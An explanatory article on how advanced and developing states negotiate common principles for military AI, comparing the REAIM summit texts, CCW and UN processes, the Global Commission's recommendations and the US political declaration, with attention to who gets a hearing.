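# How Advanced and Developing States Build Common Principles for Military AI Through Summits, Workshops and UN Talks

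## What is military AI, and why would advanced and developing states want common principles?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to finding targets. UN texts call the subject "AI in the military domain". Armed forces have used it in the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *AI in the Military Domain*. Governments now meet at summits, in regional workshops and at the United Nations to seek principles for its use that most states could accept. They fall into two loose groups. Advanced states develop or field military AI at scale, whatever their income. Developing states, commonly called the Global South, have low or middle incomes and differ greatly in military power. A country such as India, with a large army and a modest income per head, can belong to both.

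The word "military" covers different work in different countries. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that some states send soldiers to guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver medical supplies, while others keep them for combat. A principle written for combat would miss much of what soldiers do in a country where the army also helps the police.

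### Weapons, advice and supply

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. UN texts often use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate from states to promote the law of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, the system compares the reading with a stored target profile, and a match triggers the strike. The close-in guns that warships carry against incoming missiles can work this way, usually under the eye of an operator who can call off the attack. Landmines also work this way, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will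 hit, or when and where.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. US commands around the world use it to share and analyse planning data (Breaking Defense, 2025), and it has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026). Such software can combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and phone signals into a recommendation faster than a human staff could. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes the danger of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which is stronger under stress. If an officer approves every proposal for that reason, the system differs little in practice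 from an autonomous weapon.

Many other uses involve no weapon. An algorithm can route a supply convoy or allot spare parts by predicted demand, as it would for a civilian haulage firm. But the categories overlap. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer reported in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). A rule that named products would therefore cover budgeting as well as targeting. Many states have asked for rules that apply to the use of AI instead of the technology, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), which summarises the views that governments sent to the UN secretary-general.

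### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law limits how the parties to a war may fight it. It applies to military AI even though hardly any of it mentions the technology. Four of its duties matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A warship is a military objective by its nature, but a utility truck is one only while soldiers are using it. An autonomous weapon that identifies targets by that truck's outline may strike a family fleeing in a similar vehicle.

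Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must make this judgement beforehand, on the facts of the particular attack. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage just before an air raid but hardly any a week later.

Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change. The ICRC interprets this duty to mean that a commander may have to forgo an autonomous weapon if another weapon would let a human intervene and so reduce the harm.

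Legal review comes before a weapon is fielded. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says a weapon needs a new review if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. It also says states should review decision-support systems that affect the use of weapons.

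All of these duties fall on people. A commander who fires an ordinary missile at a chosen target judges one attack at one time and place, but one who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, everywhere it operates and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only if the weapon's targets, area and duration of operation are strictly limited.

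Russia contends that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty bans, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments that think the law is sufficient want experts to spend their time clarifying how it applies. They have a point, because the rules apply regardless of the technology used, and the ICRC itself accepts that a rigorous legal review should already lead to many of the limits it wants.

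The ICRC calls for new rules partly because states interpret existing humanitarian law so differently. Austria and Pakistan hold that the law implicitly requires human control and judgement over autonomous weapons. The United States considers these useful guidance on how to comply, but denies that the law already requires them. Bruun and colleagues report this division among states that all accept the same law, so accepting it evidently does little to settle what it requires. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot predict and those that target people, and would restrict the rest.

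Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a campaigners' count from November 2026, gives some idea of the demand. Jurist makes a weaker claim, describing the same 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating such an instrument. The ICRC is less prescriptive about other military AI, saying that law, operational guidance or policy might be suitable, depending on the use.

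### Principles, declarations and treaties

A principle is a general standard of conduct that can appear in a text whether or not the text is legally binding. A political declaration is a public commitment by states that is not legally binding. A legally binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol to a treaty, and it obliges the states that join it. The invented sentences below show how each form could express a commitment to have a human approve every target.

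- Principle: "A human should approve every target that an AI system proposes."
- Political declaration: "The endorsing states intend to ensure that a human approves every target that an AI system proposes."
- Legally binding instrument: "Each State Party shall ensure that a human approves every target that an AI system proposes."

The treaty and the declaration differ little in wording beyond the verb and its subject. But only the treaty is legally binding, so a government that ignores the declaration breaks a promise rather than the law.

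An "outcome document" is the text that a diplomatic meeting issues and that states may endorse. Besides principles, it may contain confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between states. It may also promise capacity-building, which means training, funding and expert help that let a state assess, govern or use a technology. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose that states first agree on core principles, then develop them into voluntary norms through a code of conduct or a political declaration, with technical texts on matters such as testing. This would lay a foundation for later instruments.

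### Consensus and voting

Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no state objects, so any one government can block it. States discuss autonomous weapons under this rule in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that when the parties met in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the parties settled for "elaborate".

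The UN General Assembly decides ordinary questions by simple majority. The UN Charter requires two thirds of the members present and voting for important ones, including recommendations on international peace and security. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and any one of them could have blocked it under a consensus rule.

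However, a resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, and a state that voted against it can carry on as before. Major military powers tend to favour consensus because it lets them block any outcome that goes against their interests, according to Just Security. The same analysis suggests that a consensus rule might make Russia and the United States more willing to join a new UN process. But a text that must satisfy every government will tend to be vaguer than one that needs only a majority.

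### What each group stands to gain or lose

Common principles partly restrain advanced states, and governments that have seen AI succeed on the battlefield are wary of limits on their own use of it. They want wording that leaves them freedom of action, but they also have reasons to want some agreement. One is interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate together, which suffers if one ally's rules forbid what another ally's software does. This is a practical matter for NATO. The NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced that the alliance had bought its own version of Maven for its operations command in March 2025, and NATO has since trained staff to bring the software into its exercises. Another reason, which rivals share, is the fear of accidents. Governments told the secretary-general that AI could shorten the time for targeting decisions and raise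 the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. If a principle slowed both sides equally, neither would lose an advantage.

A developing state's interest in common principles depends on how it encounters the technology. Where foreign or local forces use military AI on its territory, its own civilians suffer from the systems' errors. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of an intelligence system whose training data left out local customs. In a place where people ordinarily carry arms, the system may mark them as threats.

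A state that buys military AI worries instead about whether the product will work at home. A system that performs well in a desert may not perform well in snow, so the seller's test results may be of little use to the buyer. Principles on testing and disclosure would help, as would capacity-building that let the buyer run its own tests. For a state that hopes to make these systems, strict rules might block access to a weapon or an export market that richer states already have. That state then has the same reason as an advanced state to guard its freedom of action. One country can be in all these positions at once, and many governments may not yet have worked out where they stand. In 2024, 73 states sent the UN secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons. A year later, only 31 sent views on the rest of military AI.

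Advanced and developing states are each divided among themselves. China voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI that Russia and the United States opposed, and abstained on a companion resolution about autonomous weapons. Brazil, Mexico and Panama have joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in seeking a binding protocol on those weapons. India favours a narrower definition of them than most states do, and has reservations about the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Pakistan considers human control already part of the law.

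### Where states meet

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are open to companies, researchers, campaigners and international organisations as well as states. In the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work on autonomous weapons. In the General Assembly, the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, votes on draft resolutions each autumn before the full Assembly does. Regional meetings let neighbours with similar security problems work out their own positions. Unofficial dialogues run alongside all of these. Officials attend Track 1.5 dialogues in a private capacity, and Track 2 dialogues have no officials, so neither can commit a government.

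| Forum | Who may attend | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | States (though the organisers did not invite Russia), companies, researchers, campaigners, international organisations | Each state chooses whether to endorse the text | A non-binding outcome document |
| CCW | The 128 parties, who alone decide; other states and non-governmental groups may attend the expert talks | Consensus | A protocol that binds the states that join it, or a non-binding text |
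| UN General Assembly | All UN member states; companies, researchers and campaigners at some meetings | Majority vote, with two thirds needed on important questions | Non-binding resolutions, requests for reports, consultations, new negotiating processes |
| Regional meetings | States of the region, often with regional organisations and invited experts | Varies with the organiser | Regional declarations or guidelines, confidence-building measures, networks for sharing information |

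## How do workshops and conferences turn discussion into agreed text?

Governments usually draft a summit's text before the delegates arrive. More than 2,000 people attended the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports, citing an interview with a diplomat, that the Dutch government had negotiated the outcome document beforehand. South Korea drafted the text for the 2024 summit after consulting other governments. Workshops and conferences influence the text earlier, while governments are still deciding what it should cover and how to word it.

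### From agenda to endorsement

The convenor, which may be a state or a research institute, chooses the subject and the guests. In March 2024 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a roundtable in Bellagio, Italy, to identify areas of military AI that needed guidance, as its *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) records. The roundtable produced six themes, including trust-building, data practices and "the human element". A year later UNIDIR built the agenda of its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics around the same six, according to Afina and Mannsperger's *Benchmark I*. A small meeting can therefore shape a much larger one, but it cannot make governments adopt its themes. Natorski finds that states keep control of the agenda whenever the aim is a commitment by states.

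Experts often meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An official can then admit a weakness in a national position, or an engineer a fault in a product, without being publicly named. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office held a closed meeting with companies under this rule. According to UNIDIR (2026), the participants discussed how military AI might be misused and where testing falls short. But outsiders cannot check who argued for what at such meetings, and the discussions do not commit any government.

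Agreement on a general principle often weakens when people have to apply it. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis and explain what they would do at each stage. Suppose software proposes a strike and the officer on duty has two minutes to respond. Two delegations that both favour human control may find that one would let the officer rely on the software alone, while the other would require a second source. REAIM's A Coruña text, *Pathways to Action*, encourages such exercises as a confidence-building measure.

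The day before that summit, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, ran a workshop with a Canadian partner that served a similar purpose. According to HCSS (2026), participants used a management chart to set out who does the work, who answers for the result, and who must be consulted or informed at each stage in the life of a military AI system. Participants may all agree that humans remain responsible for a system but disagree about who answers for it after the supplier has retrained the software. The exercise can identify that disagreement, but the participants may have no authority to settle it.

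A small group then writes a draft and others comment on it. Experts can help write the draft, but they have little say over what stays in the final text. The OECD, a group of mostly rich states, worked this way on its 2019 recommendation on civilian AI. Experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities wrote a first paper, which government committees then revised. An official told Natorski that the chairman steered the talks towards a text that the United States could accept.

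Regional consultations give governments outside the drafting group a chance to object before the wording is fixed. The REAIM organisers held consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online before the 2024 summit. Governments then bargain, often in private. During talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights and democracy, states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want national positions made public.

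Bargaining tends to make a text easier to accept but compliance harder to check. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, argue that a norm spreads more readily if states can adopt it, verify compliance and enforce it. These aims conflict in the A Coruña text, which says human involvement in decision-support systems should be "appropriate" in view of the operational context, the task, the operator's training and fatigue, and other factors. Almost any government could accept that standard, but an inspector would struggle to prove a violation.

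Each state then decides whether to endorse the agreed text. Three weeks after the A Coruña summit, 40 of the 85 states that attended had done so, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. China and the United States were not among them. An endorsement puts a government's position on record, so that others can cite it later, but it does not prove that the government's conduct has changed. Sweijs and Romansky warn of "norm signalling", in which a state endorses a norm for its reputation or to gain access to a discussion but does not change its behaviour.

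### Four kinds of meeting

Track 2 dialogues are the furthest from a negotiated text. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run one on AI and international security for American and Chinese experts. It gives the two countries a channel even if their governments do not endorse the same document. Its ideas can also reach other forums through personal contact. At A Coruña, for example, staff from Tsinghua's security centre discussed with UNIDIR the dialogue's work on confidence-building measures. But other countries cannot take part in a bilateral dialogue, although its subject may affect them.

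In a Track 1.5 meeting, officials can tell experts what their ministries would tolerate. HCSS held a closed-door roundtable at A Coruña that came close to this format, with experts and representatives of seven states. Participants discussed practical cooperation between defence institutions and research centres, which is easier to achieve than a common position on the use of force.

An expert commission works for longer and publishes its conclusions under its members' names. Because no government has to approve each sentence, the members can recommend things that states have not accepted. The lack of government approval also makes the conclusions easy for states to ignore.

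UNIDIR uses both closed and open meetings. Its roundtable series, launched with Microsoft's support, began at Bellagio. Its Global Conference in Geneva in March 2025 was open to all, with panels, short talks and posters. In their record of the conference, Afina and Mannsperger attribute views to named speakers, which the Chatham House rule would not allow. These views include a Chinese complaint that export controls deepen distrust and the United Arab Emirates' wish to work with technology partners across geopolitical lines. The conference took place a few weeks before the deadline for governments and others to send the UN secretary-general their views on military AI, so participants could use what they had heard in their submissions. However, no one negotiated a conference text, and UNIDIR staff wrote the summary.

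The second Global Conference took place on 18 and 19 June 2026, just after governments held informal UN exchanges on military AI in the same city. UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on the eve of the conference and invited Switzerland and Pakistan to co-host the pre-launch briefing (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR (2026) calls the centre a "global, permanent platform" for AI governance in peace and security, and the annual conference is now part of the centre's work.

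A large summit is the only one of these formats that can end with a text governments endorse. It is poorly suited to working out new ideas because the host has to settle most of the wording in advance. Companies, researchers and campaigners lead discussions at REAIM summits, while governments hold their own segment.

| Format | Example | What it can produce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 2 dialogue | Brookings–Tsinghua talks | Shared terms and proposals for two rival states | No authority to commit a government |
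| Expert commission | Global Commission on REAIM | Detailed recommendations, including unpopular ones | States may ignore them |
| Closed roundtable | UNIDIR's meeting in Bellagio | Priorities for later meetings | Few participants and little public scrutiny |
| Open conference | UNIDIR's Global Conference | A public record of agreement and dispute | No negotiated text |
| Large summit | REAIM in A Coruña | A text that states can endorse | Little room for new ideas |

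### What happened to the Global Commission's proposals

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit and asked HCSS to run its secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission and worked with 17 commissioners and an advisory group of 31 experts. From July 2024, the commission met in Washington, Seoul, Cape Town, Abu Dhabi and The Hague.

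Five commissioners formed a drafting committee. In February and March 2025 the commission asked outsiders to look for faults in the draft, a practice called red-teaming. In July and August it used a silence procedure, under which a text normally stands unless someone objects by a deadline. The two rounds drew comments from researchers, campaigners, a member of the ICRC's staff and six governments: Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom. Kenya was the only developing state among them, while the hosts of all three REAIM summits had a chance to object before publication.

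GC REAIM published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025, with three guiding principles and five core recommendations. The table compares each with *Pathways to Action*, which states negotiated for the A Coruña summit five months later. Its assessments of the recommendations come from RSIS, which found that only two of the five had entered the text.

| What the commission proposed | What *Pathways to Action* contains | Outcome |
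|---|---|---|
| Principle 1: military AI must comply with international law, guided by shared ethical principles | Compliance with applicable law, including human rights law (paragraph 8) | Kept |
| Principle 2: structured design and testing must leave humans responsible for all critical decisions | Responsibility by design, human accountability and testing (9, 10, 15) | Kept in general terms |
| Principle 3: institutions must help people to exercise informed judgement | Training before operational use, and a role for military personnel in development and testing (13) | Kept |
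| Recommendation 1: anchor military AI in ethics and international law | Legal compliance, responsibility by design and accountability (8–10) | Kept |
| Recommendation 2: agree "at a legally binding level" that humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No mention of nuclear weapons | Left out |
| Recommendation 3: adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Human judgement, testing, clear chains of command and a responsible official (12, 15, 19–21) | Kept in softer words |
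| Recommendation 4: establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | No permanent dialogue | Left out |
| Recommendation 5: develop a centralised expert network | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories (24) | Left out, though a looser version appears |

States adopted only some of the commission's proposals, and in weaker terms. The commission wrote that developers and armed forces "must" follow its principles. In the A Coruña text, states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to act, and many of the paragraphs that follow begin with verbs such as "encourage", "consider" or "promote". The commission wanted national policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, but states agreed to encourage clear chains of command and the appointment of a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

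RSIS attributes the silence on nuclear weapons to the nuclear-armed states, which do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It cites a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on. This explanation is plausible, although a vote in New York is only indirect evidence about a negotiation in Spain. But it does not account for why the A Coruña text omits even human control over nuclear use. GC REAIM notes that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all made some national, bilateral or multilateral commitment to such control. The text is non-binding, so it could have restated that commitment without creating any new obligation.

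The commission's own wording may not have helped, because the recommendation's heading calls for agreement at a legally binding level, while the explanation beneath it allows for "national policy declarations", which are usually political commitments. A government could therefore read the recommendation as a demand for a treaty or as a request to repeat existing policy. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, took it as a call for a binding instrument. She urged states to pursue the issue in the General Assembly and in the review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the UN disarmament office's account of a discussion of the commission's report.

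RSIS attributes the loss of both the permanent dialogue and the expert network to cost. New platforms need ongoing staff and funding, so states are wary of creating them in a hurry. The commission had tried to limit the cost of the dialogue by proposing a yearly REAIM meeting that might later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN, but the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of a fourth. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the summit that UN processes were growing and that future efforts had to fit together, which gave states another reason to hesitate before adding a body.

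The proposal for an expert network fared better than RSIS's count suggests. The commission wanted one hub to coordinate specialists, maintain shared collections of knowledge and help states build capacity. Paragraph 24 divides similar tasks among regional centres and directories, with no central body to run them. UNIDIR's new centre may take on some of the hub's work, but states did not create that centre at A Coruña.

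It is unclear how much of the surviving text is due to the commission. HCSS notes that *Pathways to Action* refers to the commission's report, and takes this as proof of a direct contribution. But states "took note" of the report, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging it without necessarily approving it. The commission also says that its three principles align with an emerging consensus, and cites the 2023 REAIM text as one of the documents that express it. States might therefore well have repeated those principles without the commission.

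The similar wording is better evidence. The commission's guidance asked companies to proactively address "design issues around human-machine interaction, user interfaces, and experiences". Paragraph 27 invites industry to address "design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces proactively". The phrases are too similar to be a coincidence, though both drafters could have borrowed from a common source. States seem to have taken technical advice that placed little burden on them and left out the proposals that would have required a new legal commitment or institution.

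### What companies, scientists, the Red Cross and campaigners contribute

Companies know how a system works and what happens when a customer changes it. Their choices about data, testing and support after delivery affect whether an armed force can use the system reliably. GC REAIM asks them to measure error rates across different groups of people and to create ways to track whether a civilian product is being used for military purposes. A ministry that buys finished software would struggle to do either alone. Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation collaborated on UNIDIR's voluntary guideline for companies, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

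Scientists can help negotiators avoid writing rules that cover the wrong systems. At the 2025 Global Conference, a Dutch defence official gave the example of the Goalkeeper, a close-in gun used on warships. It runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch ministry does not count as AI, so a rule limited to AI would not cover it. Pak Shun Ng, a Singaporean defence official, told the same conference that delegations' inconsistent use of terms was an obstacle to common norms. Ng wanted specialists to put their knowledge into a form that commanders and diplomats could use.

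The ICRC brings legal expertise, and its mandate from states sets it apart from ordinary campaign groups. Its language may also have reached the summit text. GC REAIM cites a 2024 article on the ICRC's law and policy blog whose title describes military AI as "Supporting Humans, Not Replacing Them". *Pathways to Action* states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The phrase is common, so the match is weak evidence that it came from the ICRC, but it shows how a humanitarian position can become acceptable to defence ministries.

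Campaigners press governments to explain their positions, and they record those positions publicly. Stop Killer Robots, for example, counts the states that favour a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners can also comment on drafts, as five people from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, did for the commission. In the CCW's expert talks, campaigners and researchers generally get time to speak unless a state objects, and they can hold side events with governments.

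### Who gets a hearing

Critics can fairly object that such meetings favour people with money and institutions behind them, most of whom work in the West. Some of the best evidence comes from two insiders, Afina and Persi Paoli, who work for UNIDIR and advised the commission. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how visas and travel costs keep experts from developing countries away from Geneva, where a single diplomat may represent a small state on several unrelated subjects. When the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI in 2025, organisations other than states had to write in English. Many technical experts never heard of such calls.

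The commission's membership looks fairly balanced at first. The figures below come from HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* and exclude one European commissioner, Marietje Schaake, who does not appear in the final report.

| Region | Commissioners | Expert advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 1 |
| Asia | 3, plus the chair | 6 |
| Europe | 3 | 9 |
| Latin and Central America | 2 | 5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 1 |
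| North America | 4 | 4 |
| Oceania | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 17, plus the chair | 31 |

Nine of the 17 commissioners are counted under Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, but at least ten of the 17 worked at institutions in the United States, Europe or Australia. Denise Garcia, counted under Latin America, teaches at an American university, and Thompson Chengeta, counted under Africa, teaches at a British one. A scholar who has moved abroad may know a region's problems well, but does not bring its ministries or universities into the discussion. Among the expert advisers, one was from Africa and nine were from Europe.

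The imbalance was greater in some of the smaller meetings. HCSS lists Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Kingdom as attending its closed roundtable in A Coruña. None of these is a developing state, although the meeting was about practical cooperation, which developing states have particular reason to want.

The organisers reply that they have taken the discussions to the regions. The commission met on several continents, and Kenya hosted the African consultations in both 2024 and 2025. Nakamitsu said that the commission's mix of regions and expertise could serve as a model for linking research to policy. The 2026 Global Conference allowed people to attend online, and UNIDIR chose part of its programme through an open call for proposals. UNIDIR also trains women diplomats in AI through an annual fellowship and publishes draft guidelines for states that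 are writing a national strategy. These measures make it easier to take part but do less to change who drafts the text, and Afina and Persi Paoli themselves say it is unclear how far outside submissions shape a final UN report.

Companies are unlikely to have dictated the summit texts, given Natorski's account of state control and the absence of any commissioner from a large AI company or arms manufacturer on HCSS's list. They can influence principles earlier, when they support a series of roundtables or help to write a guideline for their own industry. UNIDIR defends their involvement because principles will not affect a product unless its makers apply them. But when it invited more companies to work on the industry framework, it assured them that collaboration "does not imply endorsement or entail binding commitments". That assurance may attract participants, but it also supports the critics'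 point about responsibility. GC REAIM adds that international law does not impose direct liability on companies, so governments must hold them to their promises through contracts and national law.

Admitting more non-state participants would not necessarily help developing states, because rich countries have more companies and research institutes to send. During the 2023 talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, the Group of 77, a coalition of developing states, joined China in demanding a state-led process in which all states could participate fully and equally. A government with few experts may gain more from negotiating as an equal than from attending an open conference.

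## What did the REAIM summits and the US declaration agree, and who endorsed them?

Each REAIM summit has ended with a text for states to endorse: the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul in 2024, and *Pathways to Action* in A Coruña in 2026. The United States released its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. None of the four is legally binding. The summit texts became more practical, but far fewer states endorsed the 2026 text.

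### Four subjects in three texts

REAIM (2023) addressed its Call to Action to companies and researchers as well as governments. Much of it lists things that its supporters "recognise", including that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring. REAIM (2024) turned to principles in the Blueprint for Action. By 2026 the hosts wanted practical measures, according to *Summit 2026*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. REAIM's third text therefore covers matters such as procurement, audit trails and communication in a crisis. The numbers in the table refer to paragraphs.

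| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | *Pathways to Action* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable (6); human oversight (12) | No transfer of responsibility to machines; human judgement and control over the use of force (9) | Accountability for actions and omissions (10); software that supports human judgement (12) |
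| Testing | A warning against adopting AI before enough testing (8) | A commitment to discuss test protocols and other measures (10) | Test requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement (15) |
| Nuclear weapons | Nothing | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use (5) | Nothing |
| Help for developing states | Exchanges that let them benefit from AI (15); training (18) | Capacity-building so that they can participate fully in talks on governance (15, 16) | Capacity-building through regional centres, contact directories and technology cooperation (24) |

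Governments in The Hague promised only to "work to ensure" human responsibility, without committing to achieve it. They were firmer in Seoul, where they agreed that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and that people should stay appropriately involved, with measures for human judgement and control over the use of force.

The A Coruña text drops that reference to control, using the word only in "chains of command and control" and in a warning about losing control. It does widen responsibility to cover omissions, so an officer who failed to switch off a malfunctioning system might have to answer for the result. It also suggests ways to establish what went wrong, such as digital forensics and after-action reviews. These provisions don't make up for the loss, because a commander can be fully accountable for a strike that nobody had time to stop.

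The texts progressed most steadily on testing. In 2023 governments said that armed forces may fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI late, but may cause accidental harm if they adopt it too early. They saw a need to exchange lessons on reducing the risks. A year later they listed methods, from test protocols to continuous monitoring, but committed only to discussing them further.

The 2026 text invites states to write test requirements into their procurement rules and to link each system to the uses it has been tested for. For example, an army that bought software to recognise vehicles in open country would test it again before using it in a city. States also added audit trails and incident reports, and warned that AI might advance faster than the methods for testing it. All this is still voluntary, but a defence ministry could copy much of it into a contract.

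Only the Seoul text deals with nuclear weapons. It calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about their use. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis on which a leader would rely. The text also calls for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The later A Coruña text contains neither provision.

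The United States endorsed the 2024 Seoul text, which included the clause, and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit that produced it. The nuclear-armed states' dislike of conditions, which RSIS blames for the clause's omission in 2026, therefore cannot by itself explain the change.

RSIS (2025) had identified the nuclear clause as one of three points in the Blueprint that could help develop further norms. Legal review, another of the three, fared better than the nuclear clause. In Seoul states encouraged the development of review procedures, and in A Coruña they invited one another to conduct the reviews. The provisions on data governance became narrower, as the Blueprint covered how armed forces collect, store, exchange and delete data, whereas the 2026 text concentrates on protecting data from leaks and tampering.

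All three texts encourage help for developing states, but none names a donor, a sum or a deadline. The A Coruña text is the most specific about channels for that help and acknowledges "existing asymmetries" between countries, but it no longer lists full participation in the talks as a purpose of capacity-building. States also dropped an assurance that measures to keep harmful military AI from irresponsible actors should not undermine fair access to AI for civilian purposes. That assurance would have been useful to a government worried about export controls.

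### The US declaration

The United States released the first version of its declaration on 16 February 2023 and a revised version that November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the revised text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. Its ten measures apply to payroll software as well as weapons. Under the first, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles. In March 2024 the endorsing states divided the other nine measures among three working groups. *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (Breaking Defense, 2024) describes the groups' leaders and tasks.

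| Working group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses; rigorous testing throughout a system's life; safeguards such as the ability to switch it off |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Training on what a system can and cannot do; documentation that defence staff can audit; appropriate care by personnel |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews; supervision by senior officials of high-consequence systems; steps to minimise unintended bias |

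The declaration's wording is more demanding than that of the REAIM summit texts, which mostly invite and encourage action. Endorsing states say that they "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they have done.

The qualifiers reduce the difference. As Steene and Jenks explain, developers must make their methods and data transparent to a state's own defence personnel, not to outsiders. States should minimise only "unintended" bias, because an armed force may want some bias, such as promotion-screening software that favours candidates with language skills. The measure on senior officials covers the development and deployment of a system but not its use, which other measures address.

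The revised text contains no clause on nuclear weapons. Its ten measures do not include help for developing states, although the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed capacity-building among the activities that could follow. The February version, quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, also included a request that endorsing states consider how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. The November version dropped this request, which may have been the most useful line in the document for countries that buy their systems abroad.

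Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the US declaration. Later that month, Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* that the number had reached 45, not including China. By March 2024 it was 54, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

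Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco were on the US State Department's list in November 2023. Of these four, only Morocco has since endorsed the A Coruña text. Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal have endorsed the A Coruña text but were not on the US list. The two initiatives thus attracted largely different developing states, so the number of endorsements for one is a poor guide to support for the other.

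Officials from 60 countries, including 14 observer countries, attended the March 2024 meeting. Mallory Stewart, then a senior State Department official, told Breaking Defense that the process was valuable because it let governments discuss their difficulties with one another. The Pentagon demonstrated its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide for officials applying such principles, and the participants planned to meet again in 2025.

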